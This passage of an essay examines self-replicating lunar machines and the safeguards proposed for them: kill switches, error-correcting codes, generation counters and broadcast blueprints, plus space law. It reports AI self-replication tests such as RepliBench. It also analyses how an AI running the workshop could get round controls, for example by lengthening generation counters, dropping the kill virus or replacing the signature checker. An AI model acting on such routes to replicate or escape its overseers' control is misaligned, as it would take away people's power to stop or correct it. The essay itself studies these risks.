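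His forecasts for robots are more cautious. In *Import AI 458*, he expects two-legged robots to begin useful work alongside human tradespeople in April 2028, and AI to be able to design its own successors eight months later. If he is right, robots will still be new to skilled trades when AI can redesign itself. He compares self-improving AI to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without outside technology. No printer can do this, and people still design RepRap's improvements.

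An AI that is good at AI research is also not automatically good at designing diggers and furnaces. It can test a new training method within hours, and the result is reliable because the method will run on a computer anyway. A wheel that works in simulation may behave differently in real lunar soil, so a designer would have to build it and wait for test results. The gap between simulation and reality is smaller for the control software, the files that describe parts and the schedule of a camp. These make up most of a blueprint, and an AI could change them as it changes any other code.

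SpaceX may try something like this, since it builds AI as well as rockets. Musk said in August that the company would train its Grok 5 model on all the data SpaceX has produced in a quarter of a century, and that this would make it "by far the best engineer". The company expected to release the model by the end of the year. Musk was pitching to investors and offered no test results, but an AI like the one he described could design the factories that SpaceX talks of building on the Moon.

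### AI systems that copy themselves

Several groups have tested whether AI systems can make working copies of themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University gave two openly available models access to the computer they ran on and told them to replicate. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The researchers had provided each model's files, a suitable computer and the software for using it, much as the Cornell group supplied its robots with finished cubes.

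*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined the harder problem of spreading to computers elsewhere. It divided the problem into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing, getting hold of the model's own files, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. It had most trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

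The institute concluded that those models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that success rates on such tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AI has advanced a great deal in the year since, so these results are better evidence of the trend than of what the newest models can do. They also don't show whether a model that can copy itself when a tester asks would do so unasked.

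Software can copy itself far more easily than a robot can, because the machine that will run the copy already exists. Computers are general-purpose, so a file that works on one will work on any similar computer that is large enough. A ten-gigabit-per-second network can transfer a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. A robot copying its body would need another 10,000 parts. Software can also confirm that its copy is perfect by comparing checksums, whereas a robot would have to inspect every part.

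The copying therefore has low closure, because an AI model makes none of the chips it runs on. The capacity of the world's computers limits how many copies can run at once. Musk told investors that memory chips are now the limiting factor for AI, and that their output is growing by about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, output takes nearly four years to double. Copies can multiply much faster than this only by taking over computers that already exist. On the Moon, an AI could fill every computer in a camp within hours, but it would then have to wait for the next shipment of chips.

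An AI model that copies itself exactly passes on no changes. In the terms used for machines, this is self-replication without self-reproduction. It becomes self-reproduction if the model alters its files before copying them, or trains a successor that can do the same. An AI that could both design a better version of itself and install it elsewhere could evolve by deliberate redesign, even if the robots around it stayed the same.

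### A new controller without a new generation

What a robot does depends on its body and on its controller, the software that turns what it senses into movement. The body is fixed when the robot leaves the workshop, but the controller is a file that can be replaced over a network. Car makers already use such updates to change how vehicles on the road behave, often overnight. If one digger's controller learned a better way to climb, every digger of the same type could gain the skill by downloading the updated file.

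An operator can send an update to the whole fleet at once, which removes the delay of decades or centuries that protects people against blind selection. A fault in the update can spread just as widely. In an evolving population, inspectors might notice that one camp had started keeping its metal while its neighbours still exported theirs. After a bad update, all the camps might start keeping their metal on the same day, leaving inspectors no normal camp for comparison.

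A software update can't lengthen a digger's legs, and the robot's computer limits how large a controller it can run. Tesla plans to fit Optimus with a new chip, AI5, in about April 2027, and 胡 reports that AI5 has roughly ten times the computing power of the current chip. Robots with the old chip could not download that improvement. Ellery's vacuum tubes would restrict updates far more severely. But software largely determines the goals a robot pursues, the orders it accepts and the limits it observes.

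People could therefore lose control of robots' goals even if the robots never reproduced. Suppose SpaceX landed 10,000 diggers that could not build anything, and an AI ran them and wrote their updates. If the AI stopped following instructions, the entire fleet could stop following them too, in its first generation and without any copying errors. The diggers would eventually wear out, and only shipments from Earth could replace them. If the AI had a workshop with full closure, it could keep replacing them indefinitely.

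## Control proposals: safeguards for a replicating lunar system and their weak points

Ellery and Eiben offer the most detailed plan for controlling a lunar replicator. They model it on the layered air defence that the Royal Navy learned to use to protect ships in the Falklands War, in which each layer could stop what the others had missed. Each layer of their plan denies the machines something they need to multiply or change.

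They begin by asking where production takes place and whether the copies vary:

| | One production centre | Every machine can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | An ordinary factory with strict quality control | Self-replicators that cannot evolve |
| Varying copies | EvoSphere, Eiben's plan for breeding robots | Self-replicators that evolve |

The argument about losing control concerns self-replicators that evolve. Ellery and Eiben want ones that cannot evolve, because these would still multiply exponentially. They propose six safeguards, and the table shows how well each would work against both routes of change.

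| Safeguard | Copying errors and selection | Deliberate redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Build every machine in one centre | Strong | Strong while people control the centre |
| Supply sodium and chlorine only from Earth | Strong: growth stops however the machines have changed | Works until the designer finds a substitute |
| Supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from one lunar site | Strong while people control the site | Weaker, since machines might reach other deposits |
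| Fix the weights of the robots' neural networks | Stops robots from learning and passing on what they learn | Weak: a workshop can build new networks |
| Let machines receive messages but not send them to each other | Little effect | Hinders joint planning by the machines, but not a central AI |
| Use error-correcting codes and limit the number of generations | Strong if the counters work | Almost none |

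Central production is the strictest of these safeguards. As in EvoSphere, operators could stop reproduction by shutting down the centre, although existing robots would keep working. But a centre that built 1,000 machines a year would need about 1,600 years to make as many as Ellery's replicators would in 13 generations. Ellery and Eiben therefore reject central production as impractical.

### Withholding salt and metals

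The two restrictions on materials are kill switches, ways of stopping replication from outside. Ellery's chemical plants need salt (sodium chloride) to make hydrochloric acid, which dissolves minerals. They also need it for the bath of molten calcium chloride in which an electric current separates metals from oxygen. Without salt, a camp could not make certain magnets, and so could not make motors. It would also lose its supply of clear glass, silicone and some sensors.

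Withholding salt, like withholding any shipment, does not depend on the machines obeying an order. The main weakness is that the plants recycle their salt. If recycling lost 5 per cent a year, a camp would still have half its stock 13 years after the last shipment. It could also give some to a daughter camp, and both could work more slowly. Ellery and Eiben want recycling to be as complete as possible so that the system needs little from Earth, but better recycling means a salt cutoff would take longer to stop the machines.

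Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, but not absent. If the soil contained 20 grams of chlorine per tonne, a plant that recovered 93 per cent of it would have to process about 54 tonnes to obtain a kilogram. A company that could bring chlorine by rocket might find this too expensive, but machines with no other source might still do it.

Blind selection would probably not produce a way round the shortage in time. It might favour camps that wasted less salt, but it would have no new generations to act on once copying stopped. A designer could look for different chemistry straight away, and an AI could start from a published alternative, such as the hydrofluoric acid process in NASA's design, though it would then need fluorine.

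The metals that the machines need for motor magnets, cutting tools, light sensors and vacuum-tube filaments would come from the remains of asteroids near the lunar south pole. Cutting off the supply of nickel would make a better kill switch than cutting off tungsten. Tungsten is scarce in lunar soil, but a tonne of soil from the maria would hold enough for about 30 filaments if each weighed ten milligrams. Nickel would be harder to replace, because one of the magnetic alloys in the design is 80 per cent nickel.

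Ellery and Eiben note that an evolving population would waste material unless something scavenged the dead machines. Scavenging would also supply the surviving machines with the withheld metals. If robots ran the polar mine, people could close it only if those robots still followed orders. Salt from Earth is therefore the better switch, though Ellery and Eiben say it would be impossible on Mars.

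### How codes repair a blueprint

The two cleat heights from the earlier example, 20 and 22 millimetres, are 10100 and 10110 in binary. Suppose the camp keeps three copies of its construction file. For each bit, a computer takes the value that at least two copies share. If one copy has 10110 and the other two have 10100, the computer uses 10100 and repairs the damaged copy.

This majority vote fails only if the same bit is wrong in at least two copies. If each copy has a probability *p* of getting a bit wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability of failure is

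3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*².

With *p* = 10⁻⁶, the error rate falls to 3 × 10⁻¹². A billion-bit blueprint would go from about a thousand errors per copy to about one error in every 330 copies. With five copies, three would have to be wrong at once, and the rate would fall to about 10⁻¹⁷.

Storing three copies of the data triples the memory needed. Ellery and Eiben call this method "highly inefficient", though they also suggest five copies as part of their first layer of defence. Other codes need less space. The Hamming (7,4) code adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a different group of three data bits has an odd or even number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it. The block takes up 7 bits, compared with 12 for four bits stored in triplicate, and at low error rates it fails less than twice as often.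 A standard spacecraft combination of two codes makes a file about 2.3 times as long, and engineers can add further layers to reach any error rate they want.

Ellery's machine would store its blueprint in small magnetic rings threaded with wires, which take up far more space than the modern chips a camp could use. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) says such memories reached a density of about a million bits per cubic metre in the 1960s. At that density, a billion-bit blueprint would fill 1,000 cubic metres, and three copies would take up more space than an Olympic swimming pool. Modern manufacturing might shrink the memory, but Ellery considers that conjectural.

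The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A burst of radiation could damage all three copies, and a faulty voting circuit could introduce an error into a good file.

Even so, codes are the best safeguard against accidental change. Ellery and Eiben think evolutionary divergence is inevitable in a growing population, and that codes can slow it but not stop it. Over 13 generations, though, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would produce almost no variation for selection to act on. Codes do not protect against deliberate redesign.

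### Counting generations

Ellery and Eiben also suggest limiting the number of generations, as NASA's group had. The 2022 paper describes a mechanism based on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as human cells divide and eventually stop them from dividing. A machine's memory would have a tail of blank cells, one for each generation still allowed. The machine would physically remove a cell before copying itself, and its offspring would start with the shortened tail. With two offspring per machine in each generation, 13 cells would limit the population to about 1.6 million.

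Making two offspring complicates the design because both need tails of the same length. The machine therefore needs another counter to stop it after the second copy. If this counter fails, the machine may keep copying itself without limit, which Ellery compares to cancer.

As a final safeguard, he proposes a stored computer virus that activates when a machine starts building a third offspring. The virus would disable the machine's neural networks by changing their weights so that they output only a list of their own values. Cutting the connections would be less reliable because tiny metal whiskers can grow across the gaps.

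The counters would have to be extremely reliable. If one in a million failed, a full population would probably contain one or two machines that could continue replicating. One such machine could have another 1.6 million descendants after 13 more generations. The limit would also favour machines with failed counters, since those with working counters would have stopped. The Avida screening experiments went wrong in a similar way, because the programs that survived were the ones the test missed.

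The workshop also builds the tail for each new machine, so an AI that controlled the workshop could make the tail longer and leave out the virus.

### Robots that cannot learn or talk

Ellery's robots would have neural networks made of vacuum tubes in place of ordinary computers. The strengths of the connections in a network, called weights, determine what it does. Engineers would train the network beforehand, and a 3D printer would build the finished weights into the hardware. Ellery's group has built a two-neuron circuit of this sort that steers a small robot around obstacles.

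If the weights stay fixed, a digger cannot learn to hoard metal or pass the habit to its offspring, but it also cannot adapt to unexpected ground. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins told Science News Explores that there will always be situations that designers have not prepared for. Ellery and Eiben found a more immediate problem. Printed circuits vary slightly, so each one's weights must be adjusted before it works properly, and the ability to adjust them could also allow learning.

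They say little about the ban on messages between machines, which is meant to stop the machines from pooling their computing power. The ban would make cooperation difficult. Under it, NASA's CADRE rovers, for example, could not choose a leader or divide up their work. The machines might still report to Earth on a separate link, but if they could not transmit at all, people would know much less about what they were doing.

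Both restrictions suit a simple machine that repeats a few tasks, but they would be much harder to apply to the learning robots that Metzger and colleagues want.

### Whether partial control is worth having

Ellery and Eiben warn about steered evolution that "partial control is no control" and creates an illusion of safety. If that warning applied generally, it would rule out most of their own plan, because every safeguard they consider practical is partial. A kill switch that delayed growth by ten years would still be useful if people used the time to regain control. The illusion becomes dangerous when people treat one safeguard as a reason to drop the others, for instance by giving an AI control of the workshop because the salt comes from Earth.

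In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues consider the same problem for evolving robots in general. They call the work "second order engineering", because people design a process that then designs the robots. They worry that robots might multiply until they exhaust local resources, or do their assigned jobs in harmful ways, such as cutting up car tyres for rubber. Robots might also come to run human affairs by being better at it. Only this last danger requires great intelligence. Eiben and colleagues think robots no cleverer than animals could do serious harm if there were enough of them.

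Eiben and colleagues favour the central production that Ellery and Eiben had rejected. Eiben helped write both papers, but the two projects have different needs because robots bred to suit a particular environment do not have to multiply exponentially. A centre could inspect each new blueprint before building from it, and test each robot before release. Eiben and colleagues also suggest using simulations to predict how the robots will evolve. They admit that nobody can yet do this for real robots, but point out that weather forecasts are useful without being exact.

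They also suggest giving robots values that make them content with these arrangements, such as no wish to reproduce outside the centre. Lipson suggests teaching robots values through many examples of good behaviour, much as people teach children. In an evolving population, though, values can change like any other feature, so the centre would have to check that each new robot still had them.

Unusually, Eiben and colleagues consider how robots might escape the safeguards they propose. They think robots are very unlikely to find a way to reproduce elsewhere, but as a precaution they suggest controlling the supply of an essential ingredient, as in Ellery and Eiben's plan. They think it more realistic that robots would stop sharing data about themselves, so they suggest fitting each with a recorder like those on aircraft. They also warn that robots might evolve big eyes or appealing sounds that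 made people reluctant to switch them off. Few people would meet a lunar digger, so they would probably be more reluctant to lose its profits than to switch off something appealing.

Some people might also object to a kill switch on moral grounds. Eiben and colleagues ask whether shutting down a population that reproduces and has evolved is more like switching off a machine or killing a living thing. They do not settle the question, but note that it could limit what operators feel able to do.

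### Machines without their own blueprint

Another way to prevent inherited change is to give the machines no blueprint to inherit. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a broadcast architecture, in which a central computer stores the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors that carry out each step as it arrives. Each constructor can help build another, but only while the signal continues. Freitas and Merkle chose this architecture for their design of a molecular assembler, a tiny machine that would build things from molecules.

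The lunar factories proposed in NASA's 1980 study would store complete plans, but the study group noted that workers on Earth could transmit them instead. A billion-bit blueprint would take about 17 minutes to send at a million bits per second, and one transmission could reach every camp on the near side of the Moon.

Broadcasting instructions would deal with copying errors very well. If one camp received an instruction incorrectly, it might spoil a part, but its daughter camp would still receive instructions from the original source. Worn tools could still pass on inaccuracies. Broadcasting would also be harder on the Moon than in a molecular factory, where every constructor can do the same thing at the same moment. One lunar digger might meet a boulder while another was on loose soil, so they would need either individual instructions or enough local intelligence to deal with the difference.

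A camp that recorded the whole broadcast would also have a blueprint. Engineers could make this difficult by giving the machines very little memory, but an AI able to redesign them could add more. Broadcasting would also stop protecting people if they lost control of the transmitter, because an AI that ran the central computer could direct every camp without needing a recording.

The Foresight Institute's guidelines on molecular nanotechnology recommend encryption for machines that must carry their own plans. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the blueprint should be encrypted so that any copying error scrambles it, leaving a mutant with no usable plan. An error-correcting code can also be used to repair some errors, and any it misses will make the blueprint unreadable.

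The choice of encryption matters because, with many common methods, one wrong bit damages only a small part of the file. Engineers could add a checksum and have the workshop reject any file that did not match. They could also require a digital signature to show that someone on Earth had approved the blueprint. The signature is one of the few measures that could obstruct deliberate redesign, since an AI without the secret key could not sign its own version. It would fail if the AI could replace the computer that checked the signature.

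### Growth without self-replication

In 1986 Eric Drexler proposed tiny self-replicating assemblers, which inspired the "grey goo" scenario of runaway machines consuming everything around them. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (abstract in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*) that nobody needed to build such machines. They said factories could increase their capacity very quickly without containing anything that copies itself, and would not have to move about, live off natural resources or mutate gradually. Phoenix and Drexler therefore wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

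In such a system, machines can make all the parts of another factory, but only when someone orders one and supplies the materials. Metzger and colleagues proposed a similar lunar industry for economic reasons, as did Shubov.

The argument is weaker on the Moon than in a laboratory on Earth, where a supplier can deliver purified chemicals and electricity. A lunar industry has to dig, move about and use natural resources, so it needs some of the abilities that Phoenix and Drexler would leave out. Designers could divide these abilities among different machines, but an AI controlling all the machines could recombine them.

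Still, this may be the most useful of the proposals, because it starts from what the owners want. If they want a million tonnes of solar panels, they need productive factories, but not factories that can set up others without being told to.

### Does distance help?

The NASA group thought self-replicating systems might be undesirable on Earth but well suited to space, where they would have room to multiply. It also recommended that the first mission stay fairly close to Earth, partly to "permit human intervention if necessary". These two positions are in tension because the distance that protects people also makes it harder for them to intervene.

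The Moon has no forests, rivers or cities for runaway diggers to destroy, and a digger cannot leave without a rocket or launcher. People would probably notice uncontrolled growth, since spacecraft in orbit could photograph new camps and detect hot furnaces during the cold lunar night. But they might not notice a change in software until the machines did something unexpected.

A radio command reaches the Moon almost at once, but sending equipment to disable machines that ignored it could take years. If the response takes *T* years and the machines double every *D* years, their numbers multiply by 2^(*T*/*D*) in the meantime. Over a three-year response, they would multiply eightfold if they doubled every year and nearly threefold if they doubled every two years. At these growth rates, people would have time to prepare, especially if the machines still needed parts from Earth.

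Distance gives much less protection if the lunar factory has the electromagnetic launcher that Musk wants, because a launcher that can send satellites into space could also send machines. Even without a launcher, an AI on the Moon could send software to Earth by radio. Isolation is therefore a good safeguard against slow, accidental changes in diggers, but it would do little to stop an AI that can redesign the system and communicate with Earth.

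Outsiders could also misuse remote control. NASA's group asked whether an unfriendly country could send false signals or software viruses to a lunar complex. If a radio message could stop every workshop, so could a forged one. Engineers would have to make stop commands hard to forge without making it easy for the machines to reject genuine ones.

### What space law requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. Under Article VI, a company needs "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". For an American company such as SpaceX, the United States would have to approve the project and supervise it for as long as it continued.

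Replication makes supervision much harder than approval. A government might license one shipment of machines and, 13 generations later, be responsible for the activities of 1.6 million. It could hardly watch each one, but it could require the company to report their numbers, submit blueprint changes for approval and test the kill switch regularly. Article VI does not list such conditions, so the government would have to decide what supervision involved. Supervising machines designed to work without people would be difficult, and the government would remain responsible even if the company went bankrupt.

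Article VIII also leaves it unclear who would have jurisdiction over machines built on the Moon. Under the text reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, a country keeps jurisdiction and control over an object that it has registered and launched, but a digger made from lunar iron was never launched. The article does mention objects "constructed on a celestial body", but in a sentence about who owns launched objects, so lawyers could disagree about whether it covers a machine's distant descendants. The duty to supervise is clearer, because Article VI applies to activities and not only to launched objects.

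Other countries could object if one company's machines covered the best polar sites, even if every machine was working as intended. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires that space be explored and used for the benefit of all countries.

Compensation might be hard to get. Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation* explains that the later Liability Convention of 1972 makes countries liable for any damage their space objects cause on Earth, but for damage in space only if they are at fault. If a digger inherited a copying error and wrecked another country's rover, the digger's owners could say that nobody had chosen the change. The other country might answer that the owners were at fault for sending a replicator without adequate safeguards. The treaty doesn't provide an inspector to investigate the dispute or a space court to decide it.

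Eiben and colleagues describe this problem as a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs but nobody is clearly answerable for it. They suggest a system should follow human interests, and its behaviour should be traceable to at least one person who understands it. A government could require both for a licence, but the second requirement would be hard to meet if an AI had designed the machines.

The Outer Space Treaty has no rule specifically about machines that copy themselves. The Foresight guidelines do have such rules, but they are voluntary and concern molecular machines. They discourage letting replicators evolve, call for error-free copying and recommend that replicators depend on an artificial "vitamin" found nowhere in nature, much as Ellery's replicators would depend on salt. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines perhaps "a bit too cautious". Freitas and Merkle wanted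 to go further and make it illegal to build any replicator that was not inherently safe.

In 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed safety standards. In the version that became law, the study covered only whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.
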